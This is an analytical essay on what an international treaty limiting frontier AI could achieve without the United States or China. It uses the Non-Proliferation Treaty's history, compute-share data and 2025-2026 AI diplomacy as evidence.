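# What an AI Treaty Can Achieve Without the United States or China

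## The nuclear comparison and the two countries that lead in AI

An AI treaty would be a binding agreement between states on how they and the companies on their territory may develop or use artificial intelligence. Some proposals would cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, while milder ones would require safety testing or the reporting of serious incidents. No treaty in force limits the training of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The United States and China develop nearly all of those models. Their governments held three summits between May and November 2026, but either or both could stay out of a treaty that other states wanted.

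The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is a natural precedent. It has lasted more than half a century even though three nuclear-armed states, India, Pakistan and Israel, never signed it (Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons). Whether an AI treaty could last in the same way without the United States and China depends on how much it would need them, compared with how much the NPT needed the three states that never signed.

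### What the NPT requires

The NPT opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and tested a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five that qualify are the United States, Russia (as heir to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other state has to join as a non-nuclear-weapon state. India tested its first device in 1974, so it could join only by giving up its weapons. The same is true of Pakistan and Israel.

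The five may keep their weapons for now, but they must not hand them to anyone or help another state to build them. The other members renounce nuclear weapons and open their civil nuclear plants to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that nobody is diverting material to bombs. In return they get access to civil nuclear technology. All members, including the five, also promise to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, but with no deadline. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that this promise obliges states to conclude the negotiations. The five still have thousands of warheads, and many governments without nuclear weapons regard this as a broken bargain.

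The treaty has done better on its central aim. When governments were drafting it, some forecasters expected 25 to 30 states to have nuclear weapons within twenty years. Today nine have them: the five that the treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states, the three that never signed, and North Korea, which joined in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 2003. The United Nations counts 191 parties to the treaty. It is hard to tell how much of this restraint the treaty produced, since the protection of a nuclear-armed ally also gave some states a reason not to build nuclear weapons.

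### Joining, leaving and staying outside

A government that signs a treaty signals that it intends to join. It should not act to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime, but in most cases the treaty does not bind it until it ratifies. Ratification is the formal act of consent and usually follows a vote at home; in the United States, two thirds of the Senate must agree. A state that joins after the signing period has closed accedes instead, with the same legal effect, as China and France did with the NPT only in 1992. Many treaties also have a participation threshold, a condition that must be met before the treaty binds anyone. The NPT required ratification by the United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and forty other states.

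A treaty binds only its parties. India did not violate the NPT when it tested a bomb, because it had never joined the treaty. Members can refuse to trade with an outsider or pressure it in other ways, but they cannot hold it to rules it never accepted.

How easily a member can leave a treaty depends mostly on the treaty's text. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, summarizes the default rules in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. A party may leave as the treaty provides, or with the consent of all the others. Without an exit clause, a party generally has no right to leave unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. An unforeseen and fundamental change of circumstances can also justify withdrawal, but only if the old circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent and the change radically transforms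 what they still have to do. Finke thinks an AI treaty could well meet this test if a non-member gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. The non-member could then harm the treaty beyond the direct effects of its own conduct, by giving members lawful grounds to leave.

Finke recommends an exit clause with four months' notice because the quickest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. An outsider that had lagged far behind could obtain enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and start building a data centre. If the notice period were longer, members might still be waiting to leave when the outsider switched its machines on. The NPT requires three months' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events behind the decision.

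### How much of frontier AI sits in two countries

Training and running large models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, and the computing power they supply ("compute") is a good measure of who can build frontier AI. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China, and the remaining 18% or so in all other countries combined, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of data from the research organisation Epoch AI.

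Those shares are based on where the chips are located. China's share is smaller when measured by who owns them. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies held just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Its median estimate is that smugglers had by then brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip used as the usual unit) into China, about a third of all the compute there, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Including smuggled chips would raise the 5% to roughly 7 or 8%. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together hold about 71% of the world total.

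The best models come from the same places. Epoch AI also keeps a capabilities index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Every model that topped the index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 held the record with 174 points, ahead of the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

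A few more countries qualify under a looser standard. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites figures from South Korea's science ministry, which counted 59 notable models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and eight from South Korea. But these counts treat large and small models alike. The United States and China account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models, according to a chart by the writer Dror Poleg.

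France and Canada have well-known AI developers in Mistral and Cohere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) places both below the frontier, using the threshold in California's 2025 AI law of more than 10²⁶ training operations. Middle powers are states like these, with real economic or technical weight but no lead in frontier AI. They have to govern models built by foreign companies, which the paper points out they can neither license nor tax. The United Kingdom is hard to classify because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and Epoch AI lists its Gemini models under both the United Kingdom and the United States.

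### How far China trails

The American lead over China matters to a treaty because it determines how long members would have before an outsider caught up, or how long an outsider could stay ahead. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's index, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Finke, writing in July 2026, also assumed a seven-month gap. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, tested DeepSeek V4, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, on nine benchmarks and placed it about eight months behind the leading American models. In the newest estimate, published in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* in November 2026, Dan Wang writes that the United States leads by six to nine months and has about seven times China's compute.

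Other observers see hardly any gap. Stanford University researchers concluded in their 2026 AI Index that the gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March (quoted in Business Today, 2026). In September, Chan and Castillo (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *As the world debates the risks of AI* that China appeared to be erasing the American lead.

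Part of this disagreement is about units. When models improve this fast, a few per cent on a score and several months on a calendar can describe the same distance. But part of it is real: the Stanford researchers have the two countries trading the lead since early 2025, while on Epoch AI's index China was never in front. CAISI's result is useful here because two of its nine benchmarks were held out, so that developers could not have trained on the questions. (CAISI is also an arm of one of the two contestants, which a Chinese reader would be quick to mention.)

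The gap looks smaller in more recent data. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on Epoch AI's index, and many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the gap in cybersecurity skill alone at six to seven months. A fair range is probably four to nine months, but this estimate is based on released models, and either country's laboratories may have better unreleased ones.

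China stays close to the United States with a seventh of the compute. In the Hoover Institution essay, Wang attributes this partly to more efficient software and partly to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. To the extent that China relies on distillation, its position depends on American models continuing to improve.

### Where the chips come from

No country makes an advanced AI chip on its own. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes how the work is divided. The American companies Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design most of the chips, and Nvidia's alone supply more than 66% of the AI compute in use. The main Chinese designer is Huawei. The American companies send their designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, though it is investing in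 plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany. To etch the finest circuits, TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, its most expensive component. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of it.

Export controls have led to a second, weaker supply chain. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed its policy several times. With some allies, it also controls exports of the lithography machines and memory needed to make the chips. Huawei therefore relies on separate manufacturing, which produced about 6% of AI chips in 2025 and a smaller share of computing power. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign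 memory.

Some of the chipmaking steps that are hardest to replace take place in Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. None of these countries leads in frontier AI, and they do not fully control those steps. American rules cover some semiconductor equipment that foreign firms make with American technology, as Brookings notes, so a government that hosts such a firm may not be able to decide alone where the firm's products go.

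### Peripheral and pivotal holdouts

A holdout is a state that stays outside a treaty whose aim depends partly on what that state does. A peripheral holdout weakens the treaty but leaves its main aim achievable, while a pivotal one can defeat that aim just by staying out. South Sudan, which has never joined the NPT, is a peripheral holdout because the spread of nuclear weapons hardly depends on it.

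India, Pakistan and Israel have been peripheral. Their arsenals are a failure for a treaty meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and a dangerous one in South Asia. But more than 180 other states still did not acquire them, and Japan's renunciation was still valuable even though India had a bomb.

AI may not work like that. Suppose states agree to a moratorium on training above a set amount of compute, to keep anyone from building a dangerous system. If the United States stayed out, the moratorium would not apply to the country with most of the world's compute and the best models. If China stayed out, the members would stop while a country some months behind them carried on. Either absence could defeat the purpose, however many other states signed. Finke sets this difficulty aside by assuming that the NATO countries and China all sign, and that only states with much less capability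 remain outside.

Whether a state is pivotal depends on both the state and the treaty. If China stayed out of an agreement to share reports of AI accidents, the members would lose China's reports but could still learn from one another's. A state's status can also change over time. In Finke's example, the lagging outsider starts as a peripheral holdout but may become pivotal when it suddenly obtains enough chips.

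An AI treaty would also distribute the burden differently. The NPT let the five nuclear-armed states keep their weapons and restricted everyone else, so the leading powers had good reason to want it. A cap on frontier training would mainly restrict the United States and China, since most other countries have no frontier developers. Drafters could copy the nuclear model and give those two countries a privileged status, which would make it easier for both to join. But if the danger comes from frontier AI, the treaty would then exempt the laboratories that most needed limits.

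## Degrees of staying outside, and the American and Chinese record on AI

A state can be outside a treaty in several ways, and these affect the members differently. A government that signed but never ratified has accepted the wording, unlike one that boycotted the talks, so a new president or parliament could still ratify the treaty. The tests below distinguish seven ways of being outside.

| Position | Test | Example |
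|---|---|---|
| Refusing to negotiate | Did the government stay away from the talks that produced the text? | The nuclear-armed states and the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons |
| Declining to sign | Could it have signed, and did it choose not to? | India and the NPT |
| Signing without ratifying | Did it sign but never give its formal consent? | The United States and the Council of Europe's AI convention |
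| Withdrawing | Was it a party until it gave notice to leave? | North Korea and the NPT |
| Joining with exemptions | Is it a party that may do what the treaty forbids to others? | The five recognised nuclear-weapon states in the NPT |
| Complying without joining | Does it follow the rules without being a party? | The United States and most of the law of the sea |
| Making a separate bargain with a rival | Has it dealt with the same subject privately with its main competitor? | The United States and China on military AI |

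A government can hold several of these positions at once, and its legal status may not reflect what it does. A member with an exemption counts as a party, but for the exempted activity it is as free as any outsider. A non-member that follows the rules gives the members most of what they wanted, but they have no right to inspect it, and it can stop complying without notice.

Signing a treaty without ratifying it binds a government only weakly. The government must not defeat the treaty's purpose, but even that duty ends once it makes clear that it no longer intends to join, as the United States did in 2002 with the statute of the International Criminal Court.

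A separate bargain between the United States and China is the hardest case to judge. The two states train nearly all frontier models, so together they could reduce the danger more than a hundred others could. But the other states would have no vote on the terms, no access to what the two reported to each other, and no remedy if both lost interest.

These categories come from treaty law, and most international agreements on AI are not treaties. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) describes the commitments states have negotiated on AI as soft law, meaning they have no legal force. A government can endorse such a declaration without ratifying it and withdraw its support without notice. Because endorsing requires so little, an endorsement is weaker evidence of a government's intentions than a refusal.

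### What the two governments have endorsed and refused

| Date | Text or vote | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Call to Action on military AI, The Hague | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration on AI safety | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| September 2024 | Council of Europe AI convention opens | Signed, not ratified | Not a signatory |
| September 2024 | Blueprint for Action on military AI, Seoul | Endorsed | Declined |
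| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | Declined | Endorsed |
| August 2025 | UN resolution creating a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue | Let it pass without a vote | Supported |
| February 2026 | Pathways to Action on military AI, A Coruña | Declined | Declined |
| February 2026 | UN vote appointing the panel's members | Against | In favour |
| February 2026 | New Delhi summit declaration | Endorsed | Endorsed |

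The only treaty in this list is the convention of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. Its parties must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and assess the risks of AI systems. It sets no limit on training AI systems. The United States helped to negotiate the convention and signed it on the first day, under President Biden, as did the United Kingdom, Israel and the European Union. Canada and Japan signed later. The convention enters into force after five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members, so neither the United States nor China can prevent it from taking effect.

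The convention also has broad exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Each party may either apply the convention's principles directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". Even if the United States ratified the convention, it would have considerable freedom in how it treated its own AI developers.

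China's absence from the convention does not fit any of the seven positions. China is not a member of the Council of Europe, took no part in the negotiations, and could accede only if the existing parties agreed unanimously to invite it. It would be wrong to count China among the states that refused the treaty.

At the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, China and about 60 other signatories endorsed a statement in favour of open, inclusive and safe AI. The United States attended but declined to sign. Vice President JD Vance warned in his speech there that too much regulation could kill the industry. The United Kingdom did not sign either, but its stated reasons were that the text was too vague on global governance and did not address national security enough.

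American resistance was stronger at the United Nations, although it took some months to appear. In August 2025 the General Assembly passed a single resolution creating a scientific panel of 40 experts and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to all 193 member states, which is due to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The European Union's speaker welcomed the consensus on the text, according to the UN press account, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

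Six months later, the United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointment of the panel's members. The Assembly approved them by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained (Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee). The Assembly had already decided to create the panel, though news reports sometimes treat this as a vote on whether it should exist. The American speech, however, went beyond the list of names. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that the American representative objected to the panel "as currently constituted" and called both it and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the organisation's mandate.

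Neither body can make rules. The panel will publish an annual report summarising existing research, and the Dialogue is a forum for discussion. An administration that objects to these bodies would presumably object more to an agency with inspectors. China voted with the majority, and its representative asked the panel to make capacity-building in developing countries a core part of its work. This was an easy position to take because no one was asking China to limit anything.

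The United States and China both declined to sign the nonbinding declaration on military AI at A Coruña, Spain. It came from a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. Of the 85 states that attended, 35 signed on 5 February 2026, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The signatories committed to 20 principles, in which they affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, encouraged clear chains of command, and agreed to share information about national oversight where security allowed.

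By late February the number of endorsements had risen to 40. The Hague text had drawn more than 50 and the Seoul text more than 60, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singaporean school of international studies. It was also the first of the three texts without support from at least one of the two powers. (Dawn's report, from Reuters, treats the two earlier summits together and has China outside both; RSIS separates them and has China endorsing the first.)

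The American departure may be part of the reason other states left, since delegates told Reuters that uncertainty about transatlantic relations made some governments hesitate to sign joint agreements. Two other explanations could also account for part of the fall in endorsements. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, an adviser to the process, said that some were uncomfortable endorsing policies more concrete than before. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which each government wants responsible limits but fears accepting them while its adversaries do not.

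Two weeks later, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the United States and China endorsed a declaration together with more than 80 other states. It supported secure and trustworthy AI and listed voluntary initiatives, but contained no concrete commitments. The White House's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The administration evidently saw no contradiction, and there may not be one, since the declaration created no institution and included no specific requests to companies.

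China has meanwhile proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization to coordinate rules and help developing countries share in the technology. Premier Li Qiang called for it in July 2025 at an annual conference in Shanghai, the organisation's likely seat. At the same conference a year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, according to Asia Times. The organisation could give China a leading place in AI diplomacy without American consent. Its declared purposes are cooperation and access, and they do not include a cap on training.

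The American refusals date almost entirely from the second Trump administration. Before January 2025 the United States had endorsed both military texts and signed the convention, so a later president could return to them without having to sign the convention again. China has refused only twice, both times over military AI. A civilian treaty negotiated through the United Nations would therefore have a better chance with Beijing than with the present government in Washington. It is uncertain how much better, because none of the texts China endorsed would have slowed a Chinese laboratory.

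### What they have agreed with each other

While the United States was resisting the UN bodies, it opened talks on AI with China. Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, which Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced on 19 May (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The first session took place shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

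The September summit produced the most definite terms so far. In a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel to communicate about incidents. Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence", so the dialogue's title does not indicate that the two governments have begun to negotiate over superintelligence in the usual sense of AI that greatly exceeds human ability.

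According to the White House, the two sides agreed to use the new term. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' versions side by side, and they nearly match, except that the Chinese government's English version has "AI" where the American one has "SI". The dialogue and the channel therefore have a written basis in two separate government summaries.

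Those summaries leave out most of what would make an incident channel work. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) pointed out that neither government had specified what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each would have to tell the other. If an American model broke into a Chinese network, for example, Washington might regard this as a company's problem while Beijing waited for a call. The Chinese foreign ministry's one-page statement also mentioned a future memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

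Trump's remarks that week make it difficult to treat the dialogue as a first step towards regulation. Just before the meeting, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China took the same position, and that the US guardrail was its Department of Justice (Naharnet, *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026). His description of the Chinese position was at best incomplete, since at the White House that day Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026).

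Five days later, Trump said that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would make it harder for American companies to stay ahead. House Speaker Mike Johnson had ruled out a moratorium the day before, saying the United States would lose the race to China. KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reports both statements, along with a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 55% of respondents thought it would be good to slow AI development. The administration's position does not have a settled public majority behind it.

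By November the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was describing a more practical agenda. In a speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The United States can offer methods but no compulsory scheme, because the executive order that Trump signed in June lets developers choose whether to submit their frontier models for government review.

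The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The account of what they agreed there about military AI comes from an official, Bessent, who told the television channel CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, gives his remarks at some length, and they contain two different standards. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Later in the interview he mentioned only major operations, saying that neither side should launch one without a human involved.

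The gap between these standards could be large. If a commander orders an offensive and AI-controlled drones then choose their own targets, the commander's order meets the narrower standard, but the drones' individual decisions may breach the broader one. The understanding's effect would also depend on whether "involved" means giving an order, approving a recommendation or merely having the power to interrupt. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, as of 28 November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

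The "minimum guardrails" that some headlines attributed to the summit have an even weaker basis. The phrase comes from an interview Trump gave to the American network NBC, as summarised in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), an aggregator's report whose quotations may have been translated into another language and back. Trump said that the two leaders thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails, but that they had not discussed what the minimum was. On the same day he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. The headlines therefore overstate the agreement, which was only that some guardrails would be desirable.

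An agreement is binding in international law if the governments intended to create legal duties, whatever its title, and even a spoken undertaking can be binding in principle. Separate summaries of an exchange of views are poor evidence of that intention, and an interview with a Treasury secretary is even weaker evidence. Nothing published about the dialogue, the incident channel or the Shenzhen understanding suggests that either government has accepted a legal duty. Neither would need to give notice before abandoning them.

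Trump and Xi next expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, for the fourth time this year. Tariffs will probably take up much of their meeting, since the two sides still have to finalise their duty cuts and decide what happens to a trade truce that expires in January. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group, quoted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), thinks that farm trade is much easier to advance than AI or chips, and that both sides may want to begin with something easy.

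### Dealing with each other and not with everyone else

In February, 35 states endorsed the A Coruña text, which included human responsibility for AI weapons, but the United States and China declined. In November, by Bessent's account, the two countries agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions. That principle is much the same, so it can hardly have been the reason they declined in February. This one comparison does not prove much, though, because the A Coruña text had 19 other provisions and American relations with Europe were bad that month.

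Nuclear weapons provide a second case. In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. In 2025 the General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/23 on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons, but RSIS notes that every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained. The A Coruña text also left out a recommendation from REAIM's own expert commission for a binding agreement on human control of nuclear use. RSIS says this was because the nuclear-armed states were unwilling to accept conditions on their arsenals.

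A private understanding appeals to both governments because each gets some reassurance about the rival it worries about most, and neither has to answer to countries such as the Netherlands or Brazil for how it keeps its word. They can also leave the terms vague, which would be harder in a text negotiated by dozens of lawyers. Habits such as exchanging test methods could later make it easier for the two to join a wider treaty. But they will have less reason to join if they come to believe that they can manage the worst dangers between themselves.

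The United States and China would therefore pose different problems for drafters of an AI treaty. The present American administration objects to international bodies with any authority over AI, and even to some with none, but it accepts declarations without commitments. China supports UN bodies and wants to found another international body, but it has twice declined to endorse principles for military AI. Moving a treaty into the United Nations might help bring in China but make the United States more determined to refuse. Reducing it to a short declaration could bring in both, as one did in New Delhi, but the treaty would lose most of its content. Neither government has yet had to answer a formal proposal for a binding cap on frontier training, so their conduct over soft law is only indirect evidence of how they would respond.

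## Who upheld the nuclear treaty while China and France stayed out

For its first 22 years, the NPT operated without two of the five states it recognised as nuclear powers. China denounced the treaty in 1968 and joined only in March 1992, five months before France. The United States did uphold the treaty, but a popular version of the nuclear comparison wrongly says that China did too. China and France are a closer precedent for an AI treaty without a leading power than India, Pakistan and Israel, because the treaty never offered those three a privileged place.

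### Washington, Moscow and London

A guarantor is a powerful state whose membership, money and pressure keep a treaty working, whether or not the treaty restricts it much. The NPT's guarantors were the United States and the Soviet Union, with the United Kingdom as a junior partner. Washington and Moscow agreed on the final draft between themselves in early March 1968, according to a 1968 French Foreign Ministry note, *The question of the non-proliferation of nuclear weapons*.

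A second French Foreign Ministry note, *The treaty on the non-proliferation of nuclear weapons* (1968), describes how the two sponsors got their text through the United Nations that spring. The United States pressed the Latin American delegations hard. The most stubborn resistance came from African states that resented the great powers' attitude to South West Africa (now Namibia), then under South African rule. The sponsors accepted some amendments, including a fuller promise of cooperation on civil nuclear technology. French officials thought these concessions "more apparent than real", but the concessions gave reluctant delegations a pretext to go along. In committee, 92 states voted for the resolution, four voted against and 22 abstained. Two days later, 95 states voted for it in the full Assembly.

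By 10 July 1968 the treaty had 62 signatories, but French officials noticed that none of the non-nuclear states among them could have built a bomb quickly. West Germany, Japan and Italy waited until 1969 and 1970 to sign, and ratified only in 1975 and 1976. Their absence could have ruined the treaty, and the Soviet Union considered West Germany the main reason for having it. West Germany and Japan both relied on American protection, which gave the United States leverage over them that China and France lacked. In the 1970s the United States used the same leverage to stop weapons work in South Korea and Taiwan.

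The United States was less successful with Pakistan, which shows that a guarantor may have other priorities. According to the National Security Archive (2004), an American research institute that publishes declassified documents, the Carter administration cut off aid in 1977 over Pakistan's nuclear plans, restored it in 1978 and cut it off again in 1979. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States wanted Pakistan as an ally and waived its sanctions for as long as Pakistan did not test a weapon.

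### Why China and France refused

France first tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, both before the treaty's cut-off date, so they could have joined in 1968 and kept their weapons. They objected to the kind of treaty it was and to the states that had written it.

China had made its case before the NPT existed. In July 1963 the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union concluded the Partial Test Ban, which prohibits nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Within a week China proposed the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons instead. On the day of its first test, the Chinese government, in its *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), called the test ban "a big fraud" that protected the three powers' monopoly. It pointed out that the United States had since carried out several dozen underground tests. It also argued that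 if more countries had the bomb, the nuclear powers would be less haughty and a complete ban would become more likely. This is close to the opposite of what a non-proliferation treaty assumes. (The same statement promised that China would never use nuclear weapons first.)

In June 1968 a commentator in the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, attacked the NPT as a "thoroughly unequal treaty". Peking Review (1968) printed the article in English the following week. "Unequal treaties" was the Chinese name for the agreements that foreign powers had forced on the country in the nineteenth century. The commentator complained that the two sponsors could go on producing and stockpiling nuclear weapons and had not promised not to use them against states that had none, while those states lost the right to build them in self-defence. He or she compared this to an old saying that magistrates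 may burn down houses, but common people may not light a lamp. The commentator also described the offer of nuclear protection to India as part of a plot to encircle China.

This was propaganda from the height of the Cultural Revolution, but its description of the treaty's terms was largely accurate. Beijing also had no voice in the negotiations. The government in Taiwan held China's UN seat until 1971 and ratified the NPT in China's name in 1970, which Beijing later called illegal.

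France made a similar complaint more politely. Its delegate, Armand Bérard, told the General Assembly on 12 June 1968 that the real issue was nuclear disarmament and that France would not sign. Guy Cabanel, a senator who reported on the eventual accession, explains in *Projet de loi autorisant l'adhésion au Traité sur la non-prolifération* (Cabanel, 1992) that France saw the treaty as discriminating against states without the bomb and endorsing the monopoly of those with it. In a legal note of March 1968, French government lawyers also warned that the treaty and its accompanying security guarantees might serve as a licence for "preventive war" against would-be nuclear states (French government, 1968).

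China and France, oddly, objected to a nuclear monopoly in which the treaty offered them a share. Both had recently defied a superpower, China by breaking with Moscow and France by leaving NATO's military command in 1966. Signing a text that Washington and Moscow had written together would have meant accepting their leadership, and reluctance to do so probably mattered as much to both governments as the treaty's unfairness to other countries.

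### France's promise and China's conduct

A state that already has nuclear weapons can damage a non-proliferation treaty far more by helping other states get them than by keeping its own. The two holdouts, China and France, differed in their approach to giving such help.

Bérard promised the Assembly that France would behave "exactly as the States which decide to adhere" to the treaty. France had already helped Israel, a future nuclear power, to build its reactor at Dimona in the late 1950s. In the 1970s, after Bérard's promise, it agreed to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. That deal and a planned sale to South Africa attracted so much attention abroad that in 1976 France created a council under the president to control nuclear exports, according to Cabanel. In 1978 France drastically slowed work on the Pakistani plant and, according to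 the accession bill published by the Sénat, adopted the nuclear suppliers' guidelines, which it had helped to draft.

France still refused one rule the United States wanted, that suppliers sell sensitive nuclear goods only to buyers that opened all their nuclear plants to inspection. It feared that so strict a rule would push developing countries to trade with one another, or with China, beyond anyone's control. France accepted the rule in 1991. On the whole it kept its promise, though late and after some embarrassment.

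The promise was also fairly easy to keep. The NPT does not require inspections in the five recognised nuclear states, so France would have faced hardly more scrutiny as a member. This seriously limits the precedent's relevance to AI. If the United States or China promised to behave as though it had joined a moratorium, the members would need to know what was happening in its data centres but would have no right to inspect them.

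China also said officially that it would not help others acquire nuclear weapons, but by the early 1980s American officials doubted this. In December 1982 the US embassy in Beijing reported that Chinese officials would not give an "unequivocal answer" about aid to Pakistan's bomb programme. Six months later State Department analysts concluded that China had helped Pakistan produce fissile material, the explosive ingredient of a bomb, and had possibly helped it design a device. The National Security Archive collection includes these documents and repeated Chinese denials.

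The National Security Archive's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009) summarises two journalists' reporting on the possible terms of the exchange, in which Pakistan helped China with its lagging uranium-enrichment programme and received uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants process. Chinese-language material also turned up among the bomb designs that Pakistan's A. Q. Khan network had sold to Libya.

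China has never admitted any of this, and the American record consists of intelligence judgements with many passages blacked out. If the reports are right, China helped to create one of the four nuclear-armed states that the NPT does not recognise. This would have broken the treaty if China had been a member at the time, because the treaty forbids the five recognised nuclear states to help any non-nuclear state build a bomb, even one that has not joined. The treaty survived because China helped very few countries, and because the guarantors kept most other potential buyers from wanting a bomb badly enough to seek one.

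### Why both joined in 1992

President François Mitterrand announced France's decision to join the treaty on 3 June 1991, as part of an arms-control plan prompted by the Gulf War, which had drawn attention to Iraq's secret weapons programmes. Rochereau de la Sablière (1991), France's chargé d'affaires at the United Nations, circulated the plan in *Letter dated 3 June 1991* and said that France already applied all of the treaty's provisions. Cabanel therefore called accession an essentially political gesture with a limited effect on French policy. When France formally joined in August 1992, the US State Department welcomed its now legally binding commitment in *Accession by France to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1992).

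China followed France's announcement within ten weeks. On 10 August 1991, Premier Li Peng told Japanese Prime Minister Toshiki Kaifu that China was in effect already carrying out the treaty and had decided in principle to join. The Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan-China Summit Meeting* (1991) adds that Li asked Japan to urge other nuclear powers to promise not to use their weapons first, though not as a condition of China's joining. In public he gave the complete prohibition of nuclear weapons as the reason for joining, the same goal China had once cited in opposing the test ban.

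Other motives for China's decision to join are easier to believe. France's decision meant that China could become the only recognised nuclear power outside the treaty. Western governments were also pressing China about its nuclear exports, and the Los Angeles Times, in *Nuclear Pact Gets OK of Lawmakers* (1991), described the legislature's vote as a major step towards satisfying them. China also wanted American reactors. The two countries had signed a cooperation agreement in 1985, but Congress would not let sales begin until a president certified that China was not helping other countries build nuclear weapons.

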